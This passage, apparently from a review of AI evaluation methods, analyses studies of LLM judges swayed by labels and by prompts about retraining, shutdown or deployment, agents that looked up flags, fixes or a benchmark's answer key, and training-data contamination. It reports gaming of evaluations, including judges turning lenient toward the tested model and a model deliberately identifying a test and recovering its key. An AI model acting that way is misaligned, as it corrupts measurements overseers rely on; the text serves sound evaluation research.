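LDS is the rise, compared with Blind, in the share of verdicts for the favoured summary. OLS is the rise for the other summary, and TS is the rise in ties. A fall in any of them counts as zero. Gemma-2-9B preferred summary 1 in 54% of pairs under Blind and in all of them under Truth, so LDS is 0.46, OLS and TS are zero, and LAO is 1. LAO would also have been 1 if the share had risen by a single percentage point, because it measures the direction of the shift but not its size. Tapwal and colleagues therefore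 report LDS as well.

The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred summary 1 when asked directly for a verdict.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

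The counts show that adding labels moves these judges, but not that the judges prefer the source the labels name. The Truth column alone would strongly suggest that they favour summaries labelled as a language model's work. But that preference should push the Flip figures below the Blind ones, and they are all well above. The paper interprets these counts in two incompatible ways. Its main text reports negligible anchoring under Flip, because LAO is about 0, while its appendix describes strong anchoring. LAO is about 0 even though Mistral moved 45 points toward the summary that the swapped labels did not favour. Perhaps the judges lean toward summary 1 whenever labels appear, although the design randomised the order, or perhaps the swap didn't work as intended.

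The Reveal-After result has a similar problem. The judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts after seeing the correct labels. But Mistral had chosen summary 1 every time under Flip, so every change moved it away from the summary that the correct labels favour. A small model may change its answer just because it is asked again. A control that repeated the question with the same labels would have tested this.

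Asking the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made them more susceptible to labels. Under Blind they now called 71% to 84% of pairs ties, much as people did. Under Truth they called only 8% to 22% ties and preferred summary 1 in 66% to 92% of pairs. In a third procedure, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes with quotations, then scores from those notes alone without changing them. The labels then had almost no effect, and the judges called at least 82% of pairs ties in every condition. This is promising, but nearly all the pairs were ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have done better. A fair test would need labelled pairs in which one summary really is better.

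### Labels for the author and the date

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested a wider range of labels on six larger models. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair, they added a sentence about each text, for example that a human expert had written it. The six families of cues were source (expert, human, language model or unknown), date (1950 or 2025), and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The judge then chose the better text and gave a brief reason.

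They define the verdict shift rate (VSR) as the share of verdicts that change when the two labels trade places. What they compute is slightly different:

VSR = S(a, b) − S(b, a)

S(a, b) is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text when it has label a and the second has label b. GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time with the labels reversed. The VSR is the difference, 30 points. It gives only the minimum number of verdicts that changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 40 of the 100 verdicts had moved toward the newer label and 10 away from it, the VSR would still be 30, although 50 verdicts had changed. The cue acknowledgment rate (CAR) is the share of the judge's reasons that explicitly mention the label.

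The table shows the results on the stories, with the VSR in points and the CAR in brackets. Positive numbers mean the judge favoured the newer date, the human author or the educated author.

| Judge | Date | Human or language model | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
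| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

The largest of these shifts are far beyond chance, and Qwen3's 74 points for education mean that the label decided most of its verdicts. The judges also favoured older authors, but gender (between −6 and +4 points) and ethnicity had little effect. Smaller shifts are harder to interpret with only 100 pairs. GPT-4o preferred human to machine authorship by 6 points on ELI5, but Marioriyad and colleagues treat a shift of the same size, Claude 3 Haiku's lean toward female authors on the stories, as negligible. The preference for human authors recurs across models, which is better evidence for it.

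An earlier version of the study, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), tested only source and date labels on two judges and found a CAR of exactly zero throughout. That result does not hold with more judges and labels. On ELI5, Qwen3 mentioned the author's education in 76% of its reasons and Gemma 3 in 58%, so the later paper's title overstates its findings.

### Telling the judge what will follow from its verdict

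A cue can also concern the consequences of the verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, gave three judges 1,520 responses to classify as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every response under four system prompts, which makes 18,240 judgments. The neutral prompt said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. The others added that models with low scores would be retrained, that they would be shut down, or that models with high scores would go out to millions of users. The measure is:

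ΔV = (100/N) · Σ (v_i(c) − v_i(0))

Here v_i(c) is 1 if the judge labels response i unsafe under prompt c and 0 if it labels the response safe, and v_i(0) is the corresponding value under the neutral prompt. A negative ΔV means the judge became more lenient. The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues highlight came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on subtly harmful responses. The model labeled 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the deployment prompt, a ΔV of −9.8 points.

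The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points toward leniency on the two safety benchmarks, but averages recomputed from their full tables range from 0.3 to 2.6. In those tables, 46 of the 72 comparisons on the safety benchmarks moved toward leniency, 16 moved toward strictness and 10 didn't change. Most still moved toward leniency, but the comparisons aren't independent, because each set of neutral verdicts is used in three of them. On the third benchmark, which has ordinary questions, judges often became stricter about refusals.

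They call it a paradox that the deployment prompt made judges more lenient, because they had expected judges to be stricter when a mistake would affect millions of people. But leniency benefits the model under test in all three cases, since it prevents retraining or shutdown and secures deployment. A judge that generally tends to favour that model would therefore be lenient in all three.

This experiment also shows how an accuracy check can miss a bias. Under the retraining prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's rate of wrongly flagging clearly safe answers on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, fell by 2.7 percentage points, while its rate of missing overtly harmful ones rose by 1.3 points. Its verdicts on refusals didn't change. The right verdict is clear in these three equal groups, and its average accuracy across them rose by about half a point. But the share of ambiguous responses it called unsafe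 fell by 6 points.

### When following a cue is legitimate

Some of the labels can be relevant, though Marioriyad and colleagues call them all irrelevant. If an answer explains a scientific fact that the judge can't verify, knowing that an expert wrote it is evidence that it is correct. The labels in the experiment were invented, but the judge wasn't told this. The date on a short story is much more clearly irrelevant.

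A judge should give a cue more weight when its source is more reliable and the other evidence is weaker. Suppose a housing adviser is right in 80% of tenancy disputes, whichever side deserves to win, and the adviser's mistakes are independent of the judge's. The adviser's opinion multiplies the odds for the side it favours by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the judge gives the tenant a 60% chance and the adviser says "landlord", the tenant's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.375, or a 27% chance, and the judge should change its verdict. If the judge had already given the tenant a 95% chance based on the lease, the same advice would lower it only to 83%, and the judge should keep its verdict. The advice should count for less if the adviser has only read the same lease in the same way as the judge.

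Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested newer judges that could check the facts with tools. In one case the judge could query a database and confirm that all 200 rows had been moved. A note at the start falsely claimed that a domain expert had found some requirements unmet. Across four judges and five datasets, such false notes overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been right without them. In a related experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved more for an expert than for an earlier LLM judge, and more for "definitely" than for "might". Those differences are reasonable in themselves. The mistake was to give the note more weight than a direct check of the database. (Some of the overturned verdicts would probably have changed anyway, since random variation in an initially correct verdict can only make it wrong. Brown and colleagues took the majority of three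 runs, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.)

Telling a judge to disregard all such notes risks losing useful corrections. The simple countermeasures that Brown and colleagues tried reduced the harmful changes, but they also led the judges to reject notes that would have corrected a mistake. Similarly, a judge that should treat like cases alike has good reason to look at past decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the recorded outcomes and the facts of past cases move a model's decisions in opposite directions. Deleting the outcomes would therefore leave the influence of the facts unopposed.

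A judge can perform better with extra material without using the information in it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges looking for errors in an answer found 61% of them without the source document. When given the source for a different item, which contained nothing useful, they found 76%, but their false alarms rose by 69%. Without this placebo, someone counting only the errors found could have mistaken a greater readiness to find fault for good use of the source.

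Whether to keep a cue in a benchmark depends on what the score is supposed to show. If it is supposed to show that a judge can assess answers from their content, the benchmark should leave out the labels. If the judge will work with reviewers' notes in practice, the benchmark should include notes that are wrong about as often as real ones, and evaluators should compare the judge's score with the score it would get by copying the notes.

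### Why the judge's reasons cannot settle the question

The acknowledgment rate, which is how often a label appears in the judge's reasons, can understate or overstate the label's influence on verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for newer stories shifted its verdicts by 71 points, but the date never appeared in its reasons. On ELI5, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's reasons, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. The prompt may partly explain why some reasons omitted the label, because it asked for a brief reason why one text was better and so invited remarks about the texts.

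An AI judge can give a true reason that did not decide its verdict. One of two decent stories may have livelier dialogue and the other a better ending. A judge that picks the first because of its date label can praise the dialogue, and if the date labels are swapped, it can pick the second and praise the ending. Both explanations would be accurate, so a reader who saw only one would find nothing wrong. The date's influence shows only when someone runs the pair with the labels both ways.

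Longer reasoning has not solved this. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences of its verdicts, and reported none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that the bias is wholly implicit, but their search relied on keywords and would miss an unusual paraphrase. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence". Thousands of passages about harmful requests would probably contain at least one of these, so the zero may reflect a fault in the search. In a small test by Kapetanovic and colleagues on one summary, asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step increased the effect of a low earlier score from 0.43 to 0.63 points on a five-point scale.

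A judge's reasoning can still sometimes show a reader that its verdict is wrong. Brown and colleagues used another language model to compare judges' runs with and without the false note. In that comparison, 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges were cases where the judge had investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the supposed expert. In other cases the judge invented evidence for its new verdict or stopped investigating at the first sign that the note was right, so its account could look entirely consistent.

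## Gold-label lookup: the system can reach the answer key

An evaluator can find a misleading label in a judge's prompt by reading the prompt. But an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, gathers much of its material as it goes. That material can include the gold label.

The harness may give the model the label, for example by pasting a tenancy dispute's whole database record, including the ruling, into the prompt. The agent may also find the label in its working environment or through a web search. Remembering the answer from training data is a separate problem because it involves no lookup.

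### Accidental exposure and deliberate search

An agent researching deposit law may open a page that reproduces the benchmark's cases with their rulings. Another may identify its task as a likely test and search for the answer file. If either agent submits the ruling it found, its answer is not evidence that it can decide a tenancy dispute, whether it found the ruling by accident or on purpose.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models at the US standards agency NIST, takes the same position. According to NIST's *Background* to CAISI's work on cheating, a solution that violates the evaluator's intent undermines the measurement, whatever the model intended or understood. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair by penalising models that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

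Motive does matter to a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its files, which would want to know if the agent tends to look for answer keys. It also affects prevention. Blocking a page is enough if the agent found it by accident, but an agent that was searching for the key may look for it elsewhere.

### Answers supplied by the harness

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaks in nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. Each configuration is a benchmark together with the software that runs agents on it. The paper examined whether answers could have entered each one through the training data, retrieval during the run, or the harness. The harness category covers answers, hidden tests or reference outputs that end up in prompts, worked examples or the agent's software.

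They rated each of these 27 possible routes as open, partly open, closed or unknown, and didn't count missing evidence as a sign that a route was closed. None was rated closed. Retrieval was open in seven configurations and partly open in the other two. The harness route was open in four, partly open in two and unknown in three.

Yang and colleagues confirmed an actual leak, not just the opportunity for one, in all four configurations with an open harness route. Three leaks were in the current version of the software, for AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and the airline tasks of TAU-bench (customer service). The fourth, for the programming contest problems of USACO, was in an older version. Yang and colleagues confirmed no case of retrieval in the configurations they audited. The leaderboard's repair record lists 29 visits to copies of GAIA, a benchmark for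 AI assistants, but a different agent from the one audited made those visits.

The list depends on some difficult judgments. The two auditors agreed on the incidents in only four of the nine configurations before they discussed their ratings. The audit also doesn't measure how many points the leaks added to the scores.

A harness leak can be worse than the other kinds because the agent receives the answer without doing anything, and one faulty line of code can affect every item. When that happens, λ in the earlier formula is 1, and there are no clean items to compare with the leaked ones. Measuring the leak's effect then requires repairing the harness and rerunning the benchmark.

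### File names in bug reports

A prompt can also contain an answer even when the harness works correctly. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source software, and each task includes the original bug report from a user or developer. Liang and colleagues found that models named the file that needed fixing more often on this benchmark than on bugs from elsewhere. The models may have remembered the fixes, but the reports might also be clearer, or more of them might mention the file.

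To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues matched 199 of the benchmark's bugs with 199 bugs outside it. Both bugs in a pair came from the same project, and developers had merged their fixes within a year of each other. The reports differed in length by at most 200 words, and the fixes differed by at most one changed file. The name or full path of a file that needed fixing appeared in 63 of the benchmark reports (31.7%) and 57 of the others (28.6%).

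At least one report named the file in 98 of the 199 pairs. Both did in 22, only the benchmark report did in 41, and only the other report did in 35. A split of 41 to 35 could easily arise by chance (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.57). The comparison counts against the idea that SWE-bench Verified is unusual in giving away file names, and it makes file names a poor explanation for a large gap in accuracy. If a named file helps equally in both groups, a 3-point difference in how often reports name the file can explain at most 3 points of accuracy. With only 199 pairs, however, the true difference in frequency could be as large as about 12 points.

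The comparison doesn't rule out that models remember the benchmark. Yang and colleagues dropped every pair in which either report named the file, so that file names couldn't explain any remaining gap, and one more pair whose two bugs turned out to be the same. They then asked two models to name up to three files that needed changing for each bug in the remaining 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark bugs and 61% of the others, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64% and 57%. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1's 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23, so the result is inconclusive. It also applies only to fairly short reports, because the benchmark reports that were kept averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed.

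Deleting file names from the benchmark because of these figures would be a mistake. More than a quarter of ordinary bug reports name the file, and we would expect a programmer to use it. The name is the gold label only if the task is to find the file. The task in SWE-bench is to produce a working repair, and the file name is just a useful clue for that.

### CAISI's cases on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

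In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published a review of CAISI's old evaluation logs. CAISI had used a tool based on a language model to search the logs for cheating, and people had confirmed each reported success. The evaluated models dated from 2025 or earlier and included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. In each challenge, the agent has to break into a program or examine files to find a secret string called the flag, which serves as the gold label. CAISI discovered that agents had found a flag in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. In four other cases, three with GPT-5 and one with o3, the agent solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough on the internet. Competitors and organisers often publish walkthroughs after a contest.

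On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI left internet access on so that agents could install the software packages they needed. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used the internet to read a newer version of the code that already included the bug fix. Claude Opus 4 sometimes read later changes in a project's recorded history, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on.

Successful lookups were rare. Hamin and Edelman found them in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. The two cases could have added at most 0.4 points to o3's score. The percentages are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases. The review also found that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes.

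Models could have looked up answers much more often than they were observed doing so. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using either the task's identifier or a ten-word phrase from its description. The results led directly to the answer in 7 searches and part of the way in 23. NIST warns that cheating may become a larger threat if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat. The Cybench cases fit that concern, since the only models that looked up answers successfully were two of the newest, but four cases are not much evidence of a trend.

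### Search-time contamination

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) define the term as a search that returns clues to an answer from material derived from the test set itself. The definition excludes ordinary sources, such as a textbook page from which a competent researcher could work out the answer.

They tested three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. They flagged a question if the agent retrieved a page whose address contained the benchmark's name from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of questions on HLE, 1% on SimpleQA and between 2% and 4% on GPQA. The check is crude because it misses copies on other sites, and for HLE it looks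 for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete".

On HLE, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research scored 20 points higher. The flagged questions could have been easier, as could the 60 tenancy files that contained the ruling. To check, Han and colleagues reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, which is a masked control applied to a search tool. Accuracy fell by about 15%, so the leaked pages had helped.

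On GPQA, the agents did no better on the flagged questions than on the others. Yet when Han and colleagues reran the test with Hugging Face blocked, Sonar Deep Research did worse on the flagged ones. The flagged questions were presumably harder to begin with, which had hidden the benefit of the leak.

The 15% drop applies only to the flagged questions, which make up 3.4% of the benchmark. NIST's account omits this, which gives the impression that blocking Hugging Face lowered performance on the whole benchmark by 15%. If the figure means 15 percentage points, the effect on the overall HLE score is about half a point. Han and colleagues warn that small leaks can decide rankings on such a benchmark, but their example is o3's 2.2-point lead over o4-mini, which is several times larger than this effect.

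Switching off search altogether had a much larger effect, cutting Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE to about a third. Much of that difference may come from legitimate research, or from copies of the questions on other sites. Limiting searches to pages from before a benchmark's release also lowered the scores on HLE and SimpleQA, which suggests that later pages helped. But a date limit removes legitimate sources along with leaked ones, and Perplexity's filter can fail on pages without a recorded date, so the size of the drop doesn't measure the leakage.

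### Finding the question and finding the answer

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of search result, because a page whose address contains a benchmark's name may not contain the answer. They are results that only point to a benchmark or a site that hosts such material, identified by address; pages that contain the question or its specific source, identified by the longest stretch of text shared with the question; and pages that contain both the question and its answer, identified by an LLM judge. On one benchmark, where people had also labelled the cases, the judge caught 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

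Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, was tested on six sets of medical questions. Suspicious web addresses alone were a poor predictor of its performance. In four of the sets, the agent did better on questions where such an address turned up, but in the other two it did worse.

The table, recalculated from the counts and percentages that Wang and colleagues report, shows what happened when the agent found the answer. The last column is the overall accuracy minus the accuracy on the questions where the agent didn't find the answer. It measures the accuracy gained from the leaks only if the two groups of questions were equally hard.

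| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy, answer found | Accuracy, other questions | Difference in overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 84.7% | 2.5 |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.4% | 0.2 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 75.8% | 0.4 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 91.1% | 0.2 |
| HLE, medical | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 23.3% | 1.5 |
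| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 40.3% | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, but the answers the agent found contributed less than that. The 4% seems to be the agent's overall score on HLE, 24.8%, minus its score on the questions without a suspicious address, 20.8%. The agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score. The same subtraction on MedMCQA, where the agent found by far the most answers, would imply that contamination lowered the score by 3 points.

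On MedQA, the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time at the step where it found the leaked answer and 90% at the next step. This jump shows mainly that the agent stopped searching and answered once it had found the key, not that it would otherwise have failed. Wang and colleagues count a step without an answer as wrong, and an agent in the middle of its research often hasn't given one yet. With web search disabled, the same agent got 89% of MedQA right.

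They also estimated how finding a leak changes the rate at which the agent reaches a correct answer, with a method from medical statistics called a Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

Here h(t) is the chance that the agent first reaches a correct answer at step t, given that it hasn't done so before, and h₀(t) is that chance without any leak. The x terms switch from 0 to 1 once the agent has met a suspicious address, the question's text and the full answer, respectively. The hazard ratio for the full answer, exp(β₃), is the factor by which h(t) is multiplied once the agent has met that answer. It ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six sets, though on one set the result narrowly missed significance. For suspicious addresses, the ratio was below 1 on five of the six sets. These ratios, too, could partly reflect differences in difficulty.

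An agent can have access to the answers and gain little from them. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so searching, including any answer lookups, raised its score by only 2 points.

### BrowseComp and Claude Opus 4.6

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Because it measures the ability to search, an evaluator can't turn off web access to stop a system from looking up the answer key.

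In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 after improving its methods for detecting cheating. In the best single-agent setting, the new check flagged three more solutions as unintended. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent setting, the check flagged 11 solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems. The model still solved 8, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

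Each correction lowered the score by three problems, but only because Anthropic treated the flagged solutions differently in the two settings. If it had marked all 11 flagged multi-agent solutions as wrong, the multi-agent score would have been 85.94%. The model solved eight of those 11 problems again, which is evidence that most of them were within its ability, provided that the blocklist removed every leak. At its usual success rate, it would have solved nine or ten of 11 average problems, so eight is not surprisingly low.

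Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, solved only 5 of its 11 flagged multi-agent problems when Anthropic reran them, although it was right on about 82% of the whole benchmark. A result that low would be very unlikely for 11 problems of average difficulty. The leaks had probably helped Sonnet with problems it couldn't reliably solve legitimately.

In two of the multi-agent cases, Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and deliberately recovered its answer key, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* (2026). Its 16 other attempts failed. Nobody had restricted what it could search for, and Anthropic does not classify the behaviour as a security problem. That is a reasonable view of the model's conduct, but the two answers still aren't valid evidence that it can find obscure facts.

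The Decoder also reports rates of 0.87% with several agents and 0.24% with one. These rates are based on the 11 and the 3 flagged solutions, so they don't measure how often lookup was deliberate. Comparing the two rates is also doubtful, because the three single-agent cases include only those that Anthropic's earlier check had missed.

### Prevention and its cost in realism

Isolation is the strongest protection. For a coding benchmark, an evaluator can install the necessary packages in advance, switch off the network, and remove answer files and later changes from the project's history. The test loses little realism if the task needs only the code, but it loses much more if the agent will use the web in practice, because a research agent's score without search is a poor measure of how well it does research.

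A compromise is to let every agent search the same closed collection of documents, as Wang and colleagues recommend, though that collection may also contain the answers. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on the first 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, it found them for 78%.

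Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. A PubMedQA item asks a research question that a published study addressed, and the study's conclusion may answer it. Reading the conclusion makes the item invalid as a test of whether an agent can interpret the study's data. But finding the right study is part of the task if the test is meant to show that an agent can answer medical questions from the literature.

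Blocklists leave most of the web available, but they stop only copies that someone has already found. HLE and GPQA require users to request access on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found open copies that other people had uploaded. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers recognise a benchmark and keep it out of training data. Broader blocking catches more copies but also removes useful pages. Blocking Hugging Face, for example, would prevent an agent working on a machine learning problem from reading documentation that engineers normally consult.

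Another option is to leave the web open and deal with lookups afterwards. The *leaderboard integrity update* for Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark for agents, requires a full record of every successful attempt and gives no credit for solutions found on the internet. This keeps the evaluation realistic, but it relies on reviewers recognising lookups in the record.

Evaluators can also keep the labels private and score the answers on their own server. This protects the answer file, but not answers published elsewhere. If the tenancy benchmark uses published rulings, an agent can find them on the tribunal's website even if the benchmark's labels are private. The fixes for SWE-bench bugs are likewise in the projects' public code. Private labels therefore work best with private or newly written cases. However, outsiders then can't check whether the labels are right, which was the first of the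 four premises behind any benchmark score.

CAISI's definition of solution contamination is a sensible criterion for what to block. It covers information beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the setting that the test imitates. A housing adviser can look up earlier rulings about stained carpets, but not the ruling in a dispute that the tribunal hasn't decided yet. A realistic test would let the agent search the earlier rulings but block the ruling in the case itself and any later document that reports it.

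## Answers remembered from training

A model whose training data included a tribunal's ruling can repeat it without tools, a network connection or the answer in its prompt. This is called contamination, and unlike a lookup during the run, it doesn't show up in a log of searches and opened files. Watson and colleagues consider court cases especially exposed because the training data can include the decision, later judgments that mention it and commentary on it. Developers of closed models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from how a model behaves.

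Checking whether a model can recite a test is not enough to rule out that it trained on it. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math, the first 40% of questions it was known to have trained on and let it continue each one 16 times. At least one continuation reached the right answer for 40% of questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 18% of reworded questions. A developer who trains on a reworded benchmark could therefore go undetected by this check. Reworded questions also get into training data by accident, when people discuss test questions online or when another model generates similar ones as training material.

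### The Zero-CoT Probe

Lan and colleagues' own method, the Zero-CoT Probe, tests for a remembered link between a question and its answer by suppressing the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before answering. With an open model, the experimenter starts the reply with "The final answer is" and lets the model finish. With a closed model, the prompt asks for only the answer.

The next step is to give the model an equivalent question that it can't have memorised. One original question describes a 12-inch stack of six books with 80 pages to the inch, and asks for the average number of pages per book (160). The new version has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages to the inch (270). The calculation is the same, but remembering "160" no longer helps. One language model writes the new versions, and two others must both approve each answer.

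The probe then compares accuracy on the two sets. (It can also use the probability the model gives to the right answer, if the experimenter has access to it.) Lan and colleagues test whether the model does better on the originals and convert the p-value into a score they call Contamination Confidence:

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) if p is below 1/e, and otherwise B = 1

C = B / (B + 1)

B is an upper limit on how many times better contamination explains the gap than chance does. C is the corresponding upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming the odds were even beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives a B of about 2.5 and a C of 0.71, and a p-value of 0.01 gives a B of 8 and a C of 0.89. The lowest possible value of C is 0.5, and it means only that the test found no evidence of contamination.

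The size of the gap is a better guide to the severity of contamination than C, because C depends heavily on the number of questions. Lan and colleagues say that C captures severity as well as likelihood, but in their own figures for one contaminated model, a gap of 10 points gave a C of 0.58 with 50 questions, 0.79 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000.

The table shows accuracy when models answer without writing out their reasoning. The developers of DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5-Math confirm that they trained these models on the GSM8K and MATH training questions. GSM1K contains questions in the style of GSM8K and appeared after both models' training data ended.

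| Model and questions | Original | Rewritten | Gap (points) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K training questions | 29.7% | 21.7% | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH training questions | 37.3% | 20.4% | 16.9 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH training questions | 49.3% | 31.3% | 18.0 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | 18.3% | −2.3 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3% | 22.2% | 1.2 | 0.50 |
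| GPT-4o, GSM8K test questions | 55.7% | 53.0% | 2.7 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 38.0% | 32.9% | 5.1 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.1, GSM8K test questions | 54.9% | 53.7% | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1, MATH-500 | 39.6% | 37.6% | 2.0 | 0.55 |

The probe separates the known contaminated sets from the clean one. It also worked when Lan and colleagues contaminated models themselves by training them on six paraphrases of half of a benchmark. C was close to 1 on that half and between 0.50 and 0.64 on the other half. The result is more impressive because the training ended with a round of reinforcement learning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that further reinforcement learning hides evidence of contamination from other detectors.

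The results for GPT-5.1 do not rule out that it remembered some answers from training. A real gap of 1 or 2 points would be hard to detect with this many questions, and Lan and colleagues make no claim about what the model trained on.

### Direct answers that aren't memories

A model can answer a question correctly without writing any reasoning and without having memorized the answer, so only the gap between its scores on original and rewritten questions is evidence of memory. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 got about 53% of the rewritten GSM8K questions right without writing any reasoning, although these questions were new. GPT-5.1 also reported using no hidden reasoning. Judged by direct answers alone, GPT-5.1 would look far more contaminated than DeepSeek-Math, which got 30% right on questions it had trained on. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, the gap amounts to about one in twenty of its correct answers.

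The gap is evidence of remembered answers only if the rewritten questions are no harder than the originals. Five students compared the two versions of 100 questions from each dataset and judged 93 from GSM8K and 94 from MATH equally difficult. Of the rest, the new version was harder for five GSM8K questions and easier for two, and harder for four MATH questions and easier for two. That small imbalance can't explain a gap of 17 points, though it might explain some of GPT-4o's 2.7-point gap. GSM1K gives better evidence that rewriting doesn't add difficulty, because neither maths model scored noticeably lower when its questions were rewritten in the same way.

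Contamination also doesn't have to inflate the score. When Qwen2.5-Math could write out its reasoning, it got 95.8% of the GSM8K training questions right and 96.2% of the rewritten ones. Lan and colleagues conclude that reasoning masks memorisation, which is true for someone trying to detect it. For someone who wants to know whether the model can do school maths, the same figures are reassuring, because it did just as well on questions it hadn't seen. (With scores this close to 100%, however, there was little room for a difference.)

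Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't prevent a model from using a memorized method. *MATH-Perturb* altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems so that the original solution no longer applied. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by 16.5%, and some models still seemed to apply the old method. Part of the drop may be because the altered problems were harder.

### Removing the help of prior knowledge

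A more drastic remedy is to rewrite items so that the model's knowledge of the subject doesn't help. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition. Each problem gives words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate something new. A model that already knows some of the language, such as Welsh, can translate without working out the rules.

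Khouja and colleagues removed the languages' names and systematically swapped their letters. The swaps had to preserve each language's patterns. For example, the Turkish suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u, so a swap must keep such pairs of vowels together. Experts wrote rules for each problem, which produced up to six disguised versions. The best models scored about 0.59 on the originals, but none scored above 0.48 on the disguised versions.

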